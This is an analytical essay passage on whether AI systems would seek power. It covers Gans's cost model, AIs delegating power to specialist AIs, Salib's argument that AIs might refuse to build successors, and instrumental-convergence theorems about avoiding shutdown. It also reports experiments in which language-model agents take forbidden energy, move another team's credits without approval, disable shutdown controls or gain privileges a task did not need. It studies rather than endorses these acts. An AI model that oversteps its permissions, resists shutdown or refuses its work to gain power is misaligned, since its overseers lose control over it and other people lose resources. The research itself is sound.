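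The two authors call these rights "not a panacea" and limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power. A much more powerful AI "may simply not need anything from humans", and would then gain nothing from contracts with them. They argue that comparative advantage could delay that point for a long time. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as the AI stops depending on humans, regardless of the law. Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) supports a broader version, which would give AIs many of the legal rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves.

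Rights could also help an AI gain power. An AI in an earlier example wanted maximal power but needed 0.16 units to start pursuing it. With the right to own property, it could save 0.02 a year and have enough after eight years. Gaining maximal power would then raise its holdings from 0.16 to 0.36, so it would stay peaceful only if future trade were worth more than the extra 0.2. Salib and Goldstein think AIs are less likely to misuse their rights this way than one might fear, partly because an AI with property has something a court can take away. But the court would have to act before the AI spent its savings on power.

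## Delegating the pursuit of power

Rulers rarely win power alone. A king needs generals, and a general with an army may take the throne. An agent that delegates the pursuit of power therefore also runs the risk that the delegate will keep the power it wins.

Take the case with equal holdings and *k* = 0.8, where maximal power left the AI with 0.6 units. Suppose now that the AI can get this power only by switching on a second AI. With probability *q*, the second AI hands over the proceeds. Otherwise it keeps them, along with everything the first AI already had. On average, the first AI ends up with

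*qN*(1) = *F*(1) − *c*(1) − (1 − *q*)*N*(1),

so losing control acts like an extra cost of (1 − *q*)*N*(1). If the first AI could earn 0.1 units by trading instead, delegating is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 17%. An AI with the square-root payoff would need about 41%.

In Williamson's model of firms, control weakens because messages become distorted on the way down, even when everyone wants the same thing. Here the problem is that the delegate may want something else. Gans argues that *q* would effectively be zero, so a paperclip AI would never delegate the pursuit of power.

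### Gans's two assumptions

Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals (A1), and that gaining power takes special abilities (A2). Together, these assumptions mean that a paperclip AI can become powerful only by switching on a specialist, which he calls a power accumulation AI. The specialist's payoff is the amount of power it has.

Gans defends A1 by appealing to the division of labour, which Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. A paperclip AI might build one AI to research how to turn wood products into metal for paperclips, and another to accumulate power by attacking and pulling down buildings for their metal.

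Gans acknowledges that A1 goes further than the usual argument for specialisation, which explains why a specialist would be faster but not why a generalist could make no progress. If the paperclip AI could gain power by itself, but less efficiently, with *k* at 2 instead of 0.8, it would stop at a power level of 0.5 and have 0.25 units left. It would delegate only if *q* were above about 42%. If it distrusted specialists, this AI would end up less powerful, but it would still take half of what people own.

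### When a delegate becomes a threat

Gans defines a control problem for any agent, human or AI, that can switch on another AI. If the creator has strength *s* and the new AI has strength *s*<sub>A</sub>, the problem arises when three conditions hold:

- The two have different interests.
- The new AI's ideal amount of resources is more than *F*(*s*), the total held by agents no stronger than its creator.
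- The new AI is stronger than its creator, so *s*<sub>A</sub> > *s*.

The creator is certain to lose everything only if the new AI wants all it can take. Gans concludes that the creator loses all its resources when the three conditions hold, but an AI with limited wants might spare it. For example, if everyone has equal holdings, an AI at level 0.9 whose creator is at 0.4 could meet all three conditions, take 0.5 units from the people between them, and leave its creator alone.

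On Gans's definition, the problem exists only when all the conditions hold. He cites a model in which an AI lets a person keep control of its off switch because the person may have information the AI lacks. This AI has the same goal as the person, so its interests do not conflict with its creator's.

### Why the paperclip AI leaves the specialist off

Gans's Proposition 3 states that, under A1 and A2, no AI with another goal will switch on a power accumulation AI. The proof has four steps.

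1. The paperclip AI starts with a power level of zero and can raise it only by switching on the specialist.
2. A specialist with any power at all is stronger than its creator. It also has a different goal, and its appetite for resources has no limit, so all three conditions hold.
3. The specialist takes the paperclip AI's resources as well as other people's, spends everything on becoming more powerful and returns nothing.
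4. The paperclip AI would therefore make no paperclips if it switched the specialist on, and some if it did not. It leaves the specialist off.

The result does not require the conditions of Proposition 2, under which an AI would seek maximal power. The specialist only has to overpower its creator, which has no power.

The third step has a gap. Gans says the specialist would return nothing even under a rule requiring it to hand over whatever it did not spend on power. This is true if *k* is 4, because the specialist runs out of resources at a power level of 0.5. But if *k* is 0.8, it reaches the maximum power level with 0.6 units left, and the rule would then make delegation very profitable. To close the gap, Gans would have to argue that nobody could enforce the rule against such a strong agent, or that the specialist would always find another use for its resources.

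The fourth step works only if the paperclip AI has something to lose. In the model it starts with no resources, and an AI that has none and can't make any risks nothing by delegating. Gans says in his conclusion that powerless AIs would get their resources through voluntary trade. But the jungle economy has no trade, and a powerless AI could not keep what it bought there. The proposition makes more sense in a society where the law already protects the weak, including AIs or their owners.

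Unlike power specialists, research specialists pass this test. A research AI has no power over its creator, which can stop supplying it with resources. The research AI also will not switch on a power accumulation AI, because Proposition 3 applies to it too. A paperclip AI can therefore keep getting better at making paperclips without gaining the ability to rob anyone.

That depends on separating research from power. An AI that studies factory software to make it run faster may discover a flaw that gives access to every computer running the same program. An AI that designs a weapon but never operates it has done research, but whoever has the design has gained power. Assumption A2 rules out this route from research to power.

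Gans concludes that a paperclip AI limited to voluntary trade could not make people worse off. This does not follow, even if Proposition 3 holds. The AI could outbid people for land and energy without stealing anything, much as tractors displaced horses.

### Ways around the result

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) notes that a 2017 year-end review of AI safety papers called Gans's assumptions highly debatable. A specialist in gaining power needs special abilities, but not obviously a special goal. The paperclip AI could build a specialist that wanted only paperclips.

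Gans replies to a version of this objection. Suppose the specialist's goal is to gain enough power, hand the proceeds to the paperclip AI and then stop. It has no reason to exist once it has finished, but it can't be sure that it has. If it thinks its creator might need it again, it won't switch itself off, because that can't be undone. If it thinks it might need more power, it will keep accumulating power with resources that could have become paperclips. By then it is also stronger than its creator, who again faces the problem of controlling it.

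The reply shows only that the specialist would waste some of its resources. In the case with *k* = 0.8, suppose the specialist reaches the top and spends half of the remaining 0.6 units on unnecessary precautions. The paperclip AI still gets 0.3 units, three times what it could earn by trading. And if both AIs want as many paperclips as possible and don't care who makes them, it hardly matters which of them has the steel.

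An AI might also learn to gain power without building another AI. Gans concedes that this would undo his result. If an AI can change itself and still commit to its original goal, the analysis returns to the case of an agent that gains power directly, as in Proposition 2. He says he can't determine in the paper whether this is possible. In his summary for VoxEU, Gans allows that the danger would also return if AIs could solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". But an AI doesn't need perfect confidence to delegate. In the opening example, the risk-neutral AI would delegate if it had a 17% chance of keeping control, and it would accept a smaller chance for a larger prize.

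Keeping the specialist weak would also help, since a control problem requires the new AI to be stronger than its creator. The paperclip AI in Proposition 3 can't do this because its own power is zero. An AI at level 0.5 could safely employ a specialist at level 0.3, though only for jobs that needed no more power than that. It could also employ several specialists, each too weak to overthrow it. This would be safe in the jungle model, which has no coalitions, but in reality the specialists might join forces.

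### Why an AI might not want a better successor

Salib, a law professor who co-wrote the proposal for AI rights, makes a broader argument that does not depend on Gans's assumptions. People fear more capable AIs because ability does not guarantee good goals, because almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources, and because nobody knows how to make sure that a new AI has the intended goal. An AI that could build a more capable one would have the same reasons to fear it, though Salib uses words like "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act. In his example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the computers its creator runs on.

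Salib also has a better answer than Gans to the suggestion that an AI could copy its own goal. An AI may learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward in training, as the CoinRun agent did. In another example from Salib, a system rewarded for opening chests kept collecting keys even when it had more than enough to open them all.

The same could happen to a paperclip AI. Suppose it was rewarded in training for making paperclips and learned to value bending metal into their shape. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI would regard its work as a waste of metal. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among its billions of parameters, which no one could do when Salib wrote.

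Exact copies of a system would share its real goal, but this may not make them allies. If the goal is to maximise the metal that *I* bend, every copy is a competitor. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

An AI could run faster on better hardware with its goal mostly intact, but it would probably attract attention if it had to build a chip factory. Salib regards this kind of speedup as a limited form of self-improvement. But he grants elsewhere that millions of freely cooperating human-level AIs could together amount to a superintelligence, so an AI whose goal did not refer to the AI itself might become very powerful just by copying itself.

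A commenter on Manheim's post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* raises a related objection, arguing that an AI as good at research as the best humans could probably find ways to improve without changing its values much. It could choose its own study material, for example, or reuse the training method that produced it. If the improvement would let it take over the world, it might accept some change in its values in exchange.

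*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. It suggests that an AI could do this by designing a successor that is much easier to understand. This would weaken Salib's argument, because the AI could then check what the successor wanted.

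An AI that doesn't delegate also runs a risk because, as Salib notes, people are likely to stop running old models when they build better ones. He offers this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for an AI to gamble on a successor of its own. If the prospect of replacement reduced the value of trading from 0.1 units to 0.02, the AI in the opening example would delegate even with only a 3.3% chance of keeping control.

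### Three abilities and their order

According to Salib, whether an AI would improve itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor (making sure it shares the AI's goals).

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising risk, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
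| Recognising risk, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improving, recognising risk, aligning | Improves, then stops when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognising risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Aligning first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects the order in the top row because he thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and aligning a successor is the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter machine might have different goals, and GPT-4 could explain it. Few people can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while once AIs are roughly as capable as humans, "at least if AIs have their way". People could use the pause to solve alignment first.

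Salib argues that if alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it soon too. But the problem may be only slightly too hard for people, in which case, as a commenter on Manheim's post points out, a machine a little smarter than us might solve it. The AI could then pass on its own goals, which need not be good for people. In *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, a 2024 podcast interview with Alan Rozenshtein, Salib accepts that such a system might solve alignment faster than people could, and says that "there are no guarantees".

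The AIs would also have to hold back together. Salib thinks they might manage this better than rival companies do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code. But another commenter on Manheim's post expects each AI to reason, as companies do now, that a competitor's AI will go ahead if it refuses. Developers would also favour AIs that believed their successors were safe, because these AIs would get more research done.

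### Helping to build the next model

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

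It is hard to say exactly how much AI contributes, because producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to model the difference, though some colleagues disagree with the conclusions. If coding is half of a project and AI can't speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double the pace.

Progress has not levelled off, even though today's models can explain the risk of building something smarter and can do some of the work involved. This is evidence against the plateau as a forecast, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would choose. Salib predicted a pause only if AIs had a say, and he excluded systems that people use as tools to improve AI. In the 2024 interview he also said that companies were deliberately building models to help with AI research and hoped to train new models on text written by existing ones, both of which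 let a model contribute to its successor without deciding anything.

Refusing might not achieve much either. Manheim urges AIs to refuse, but concedes that a company could punish a model for refusing or retrain it until it cooperated. If a model cooperates after that kind of training, we learn little about whether it would have preferred to hold back. A model may also have no lasting goal for a successor to threaten, or it may have one and not mind being replaced if it expects the successor to share that goal.

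A fair test would need an AI that had a long-term goal, understood that its successor might not share it, and could refuse to build the successor without being retrained or replaced. Nobody has run such a test. The closest thing in the discussion of Manheim's post is a set of tabletop exercises in which people played the AIs. According to a commenter, the AIs in one exercise were all misaligned and refused to improve themselves rapidly because they did not think they could control the result. In another, the American AI refused to work on more capable systems until people it trusted were in charge. These exercises show that people find the argument persuasive when they imagine being an AI, which is weak evidence about real AIs. The second exercise also shows how refusing to build a successor could be a way of gaining power.

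Gans and Salib describe an AI that decides whether to create something more powerful than itself. At present a company makes that decision, pays for the training and takes the risk of losing control. However cautious the existing model is, its successor can start out with abilities without either AI having to give up anything for them.

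## Would agents with different goals all seek power?

A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that looks for a cure for cancer want different things, but both could use more electricity, computers and money. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis starts from overlaps like this and ends with a prediction about what many intelligent agents will do. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

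- *Goal Realization*: power would help achieve a wide range of final goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would seek power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would disempower humanity permanently.

Money is useful for almost anything, but many people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Even fewer people want to rule the world than would rob a bank, and the rest are not deterred only by fear of failure.

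In the cost model, whether power is useful depends only on the takings, *F*(*y*), but whether an agent seeks it also depends on the cost. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true of an agent only if its best choice lies at or near the maximum.

### Why agents in the cost model agree

In Gans's model, agents that can always use more resources choose the same level of power, because each wants the largest net resources, whatever its goal. With equal holdings and *k* = 2, AIs with the goals of making paperclips, writing poems and curing cancer all choose a power level of 0.5. With *k* = 0.8, all three choose the maximum. If power uses up more resources than it brings in at every level, all three choose none.

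This uniformity comes from assuming a single all-purpose resource. Suppose instead that a person of strength *s* owns 2*s* units of steel and 2(1 − *s*) units of farmland, so the strong own most of the steel and the weak own most of the farmland. Each AI wants only one of the two, and reaching level *y* uses up 0.4*y*² units of that resource. The steel AI ends up with 0.6*y*², so it goes to the highest level. The farmland AI ends up with 2*y* − 1.4*y*², so it stops at about 0.71. An AI that needs only sunlight in deep space, which nobody owns, gains nothing by robbing people.

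This result also depends on assuming that all agents have the same cost curve. Take two AIs with the same goal and equal holdings, one a skilled persuader with *k* = 0.8 and the other a clumsy one with *k* = 4. The skilled persuader seeks the maximum amount of power, while the clumsy one stops at 0.25.

Gans's AI places no value on what people keep. Suppose instead that it values each unit they keep at a fraction *a* of a unit of its own. With equal holdings, its best level of power is then the smaller of 1 and (1 − *a*)/*k*.

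| Value of a unit that people keep (*a*) | Best level if *k* = 0.8 | Best level if *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate concern for people restrains the AI when gaining power takes a lot of resources, but when it takes few, an AI that values people's resources 90% as much as its own still takes everything. An AI that flatly refused to steal would stay at zero in every row.

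### Taking that pays for itself

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a definition to account for the resources an agent uses up in taking more. The paper divides the universe into regions, one of which might be where people live. At each step, the agent chooses its actions and the resources to use in every region, aiming for the highest total value across all of them. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra ones. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later give it back. The formal definition is stricter than this example because every action along the way must give back what it used, which excludes plans that lose resources before gaining more.

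Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates their results as three theorems:

1. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it can add a cheap lunch there to its best plan and do just as well, provided that the two don't compete for resources.
2. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could by taking nothing from the region, every best plan takes something.
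3. The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or X. The agent gets a unit of energy by burning a 1, which turns it into an X, or waste. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants 1s everywhere but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose people's region has ten 1s and a weight of 4, and the agent's favourite region has ten 0s and a weight of 5. Burning a 1 in people's region loses 4 but provides the energy to gain 5 in the favourite region, so the agent burns all ten. If its favourite region had only six 0s, it would burn six and leave four.

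Thorstad replies that designers would choose the weights, and that if they gave people's region the higher one, the agent would move resources into it. The example also assumes that taking people's resources requires no others, since burning a bit uses up only that bit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise that the resources needed for acquisition matter in general. They say that anyone who expects an indifferent machine to leave people alone has to argue that people's resources would not be worth what it takes to acquire them. The theorems do not settle that question, because they apply only where taking resources already yields at least as much as it uses.

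### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count goals instead of adding up resources. Their main example is a small map. From the starting point, an agent can do one of three things:

- switch off and stay off for ever;
- go left into a room with a lower and an upper spot, where it can stay in the lower spot but must leave the upper one after a single step;
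- go right into a room with a lower and an upper spot, where it can stay in either.

Once inside a room, the agent can't leave it. At every step it gets a reward that depends on where it is, and a goal is simply a list of rewards, one for each place. The power of a place *s* is what the best plan from there would earn per step, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

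Here γ is the discount factor, *V*(*s*) is the discounted total reward from the best plan, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being at *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. The lower spot on the left has a power between these, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can visit the upper spot only every other step.

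The same map shows which action most goals favour. It has five spots if we count being off as one. If one spot is worth 1, another 0.8 and the other three nothing, there are 20 ways to place the two rewards. We assume the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

| Spot worth 1 | Cases where switching off is best | Cases where going left is best | Cases where going right is best |
|---|---|---|---|
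| Off | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left room, lower | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Left room, upper | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right room, lower | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Right room, upper | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Going right is best twice as often as going left, and staying on is better for the agent in 15 of the 20 cases. More generally, Turner and colleagues proved that in maps of this kind, avoiding shutdown is a best choice under at least half of the ways to shuffle any list of rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that figure to three quarters in a toy map.

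No move on this map has a penalty or a risk of failure. Adding an unpleasant spot on the way to the right-hand room would not affect an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because the agent would pass through it only once. A risk of failure would matter more. If going right works only half the time and otherwise switches the agent off, going right is best in 6 of the 20 cases instead of 10, and going left is best in 9 instead of 5. The theorem no longer supports going right, because it requires the right-hand branch to contain a copy of everything the left-hand branch offers, and the risk of being switched off means that it doesn't.

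### Free options and costly ones

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), an agent's power depends on the lotteries it can choose between, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney then asks what an agent with random goals would do, assuming that it maximises its expected payoff, that it is not indifferent between all outcomes, and that nothing about the outcomes makes it more likely to prefer one to another.

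Free options and free information never hurt such an agent, because it can still do whatever it would have done without them. For example, someone who reads a free weather forecast can keep their original plans.

This changes when seeking power means giving something up, because the agent may lose access to lotteries it had before. Suppose an official can keep a quiet job for certain or attempt a coup that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ends in prison. After a successful coup, the official could take the throne or return to the quiet job. Only the coup offers a chance at the throne, but attempting it means the official is no longer certain of keeping the job. If the official values the throne at 1 and prison at 0, the coup has an expected value of 0.6, so an official who values the job at 0.5 attempts it and one who values the job at 0.7 does not.

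Tarsney proves results for four definitions of power. Relabelling means swapping outcomes, as when a chance of tea replaces an equal chance of coffee.

| Option A gives more power than option B if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| A includes every lottery in B and some others | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B in every direction | is certain to choose A |
| A includes every lottery in B and some others, after relabelling | is at least as likely to choose A |
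| A extends B in every direction, after relabelling | is more likely to choose A |

Extra money might extend an agent's options in every direction, if it made the agent more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal was. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit the two definitions without relabelling, because most options rule something out.

### Why some options have no ranking

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which option agents with random goals are more likely to choose. The proof works for any number of outcomes. With four, for example, the options could be two seats on a hiring committee considering four candidates. The holder of one seat can reject a candidate, and a random draw then decides between the other three. The holder of the other can raise one candidate's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each.

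A member who likes three of the four candidates prefers the seat that can reject one, because rejecting the fourth guarantees a good result, while the other seat gives only a 5/6 chance of one. A member who likes just one candidate prefers the other seat, which raises that candidate's chance to 1/2, because rejecting a rival would raise it only to 1/3. Which seat is more powerful therefore depends on how many candidates the member likes, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the member's goals.

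The cost model avoids this difficulty by measuring all power on one scale, from 0 to 1. Real forms of power may not fit on a single scale, because a veto, an army and a large audience are useful for different things.

Tarsney's results are more informative about absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nobody who maximises expected payoff would turn it down as a gift, and many would run large risks to get it. Tarsney leaves open how many would try when the attempt could fail, but a simple example shows how the number depends on what they would get by not trying. Suppose success gives an agent its favourite outcome, worth 1, and failure gives it its worst, worth 0. Suppose also that the value of not trying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across agents. An agent tries if its chance of success is greater than the value of not trying, so 10% of agents try when the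 chance is 10%, and 90% try when it is 90%. If agents are easier to please, and the value of not trying is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, none of them try when the chance is 80%, and half try when it is 90%.

### How strong is the bias?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives agents random desires and finds that they tend to leave less to chance and to protect the desires they have. By Thorstad's account, they also tend to keep their options open. But keeping options open is different from seeking power over people. Gallow argues that disempowering humans could even close options off, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

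Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but we learn nothing from that about what agents will do. Gans's definition avoids this problem because, under it, power requires giving something up and may not be worth it.

Tarsney replies that even the simple results show that some agents would give up other things or take risks to gain power. Even a weak bias toward seeking power may be concerning. Tarsney would consider a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power more than enough reason to worry.

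Thorstad objects that the theorems do not show that a catastrophe would follow. Turner and colleagues show that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, but an agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. They also define power only as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek too.

Thorstad then challenges the counting argument by replacing the off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. In the second case, we learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

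I think the objection succeeds against the counting argument but leaves the cost model standing.

An AI that wants steel can get none in Dreamland or while switched off, so it avoids both, however many states Dreamland has. This argument applies only to goals that more resources would help achieve.

Thorstad's most fundamental objection is to shuffling an agent's values among outcomes. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values gives a counterpart who prefers to rob her, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Training doesn't assign values at random either. Thorstad adds that the systems usually cited as having learned the wrong goals, such as the one that hoarded keys, are very simple. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it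 refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if offered a less obvious shortcut. The earlier table also shows that an AI may need to care about people almost as much as about its own goal if power is easy to gain. Carlsmith's version of the argument for catastrophe requires only that some misaligned systems seek power, not that most possible agents would. But Thorstad is right that we cannot learn from shuffling whether training will produce such a system, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random.

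Other philosophers disagree about how much convergence shows. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite it as one reason to doubt that people will manage to align very powerful AIs. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the cost model, an action promotes a goal if it leaves more resources for that goal.

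### What language models do

Experiments can test Goal Pursuit on a small scale. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) puts four copies of a language model in a 13-turn survival game. Each copy uses 1 unit of energy per turn. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a power grid. The instructions warn that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it is forbidden because it harms people.

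The researchers tested 11 models in 570 runs and varied how much energy was available. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B used it 31.3 times per game when energy was scarce and 19.7 times when every copy started with enough to survive. Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly with scarcity.

Scarcity therefore matters for some models, but models can also take energy they don't need. In the easy version, Qwen's copies took about 197 units from the grid, although the four of them needed only 52 in total to survive and already had that much. An agent that cared only about surviving would have had no reason to take any. The copies may have been following a habit or treating the game as a contest to collect energy.

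*InstrumentalEval*, a 2025 benchmark, tests for instrumental goals more directly. Its creators asked whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, makes such goals more likely. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes the benchmark's tests as narrow and only moderately realistic, and says they don't separate what models can do from what they tend to do.

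Their own experiment gives AI agents ordinary office work on a computer. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of money. The agent can cut usage and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the approval it needs. In other tasks, it can use someone else's computing account or disable the controls that will shut a machine down. The researchers ran seven tasks in eight versions on ten models, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The reported differences between versions imply the following counts.

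| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the best evidence here that the models took shortcuts as a means to an end. It comes close to testing what happens when the link between power and what it brings is broken, since only the usefulness of the shortcut changed and permission stayed the same. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, which also fits the cost model, because an agent with a worse alternative gains more from taking the shortcut. Dramatic language about the stakes made almost no difference.

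The models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and together accounted for two thirds of all cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official route was blocked in the cloud task, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In most cases the agent tried the official route first and took the shortcut only after it had problems.

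In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models control of a Linux computer and a series of maintenance tasks. Another model read the records and flagged power-seeking, such as acquiring privileges that a task did not need, in 51 of 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers agreed on 40 of these. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started on future tasks without being asked. The researchers attributed much of this behavior to hallucination.

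Warning the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests did not raise the overall rate. Before correction, the rate was 2% without the warning and 1% with it, a difference too small to mean much in an experiment of this size. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the warning by going back to repair earlier tasks, and said openly that it was doing so to stay above 70%.

### The missing price

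None of these experiments varied the cost of power while keeping its benefit the same. Mohammadi and Yavari varied need. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied usefulness, permission, monitoring, stakes and the alternative. Azarm and colleagues varied a threat and a warning about oversight. Monitoring might have suggested a penalty to the agents, but nobody told them how large it would be. Two extra shortcuts in 210 runs are also weak evidence about monitoring's effect.

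In the cost model, varying the price of a shortcut is the decisive test of why an agent uses it. Suppose a shortcut brings in 50 credits and the agent pays for it from its own budget. An agent that wants the credits only for its task should use the shortcut at a price of 40 and refuse it at 60. An agent that also values control would sometimes pay 60, and one that acts from habit might barely respond to the price. Letting agents choose how many accounts to seize would show whether they seize only some or go from none to all as the price falls.

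A test of convergence would also have to give agents different goals in the same setting. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used seven tasks, but each had its own shortcut, so a difference between tasks could come from the goal or the shortcut. The cost model predicts that agents with different goals will stop at the same point when they face the same shortcut at the same costs. If they stopped at different points, their scruples, skills or resource needs would matter more than the model predicts.
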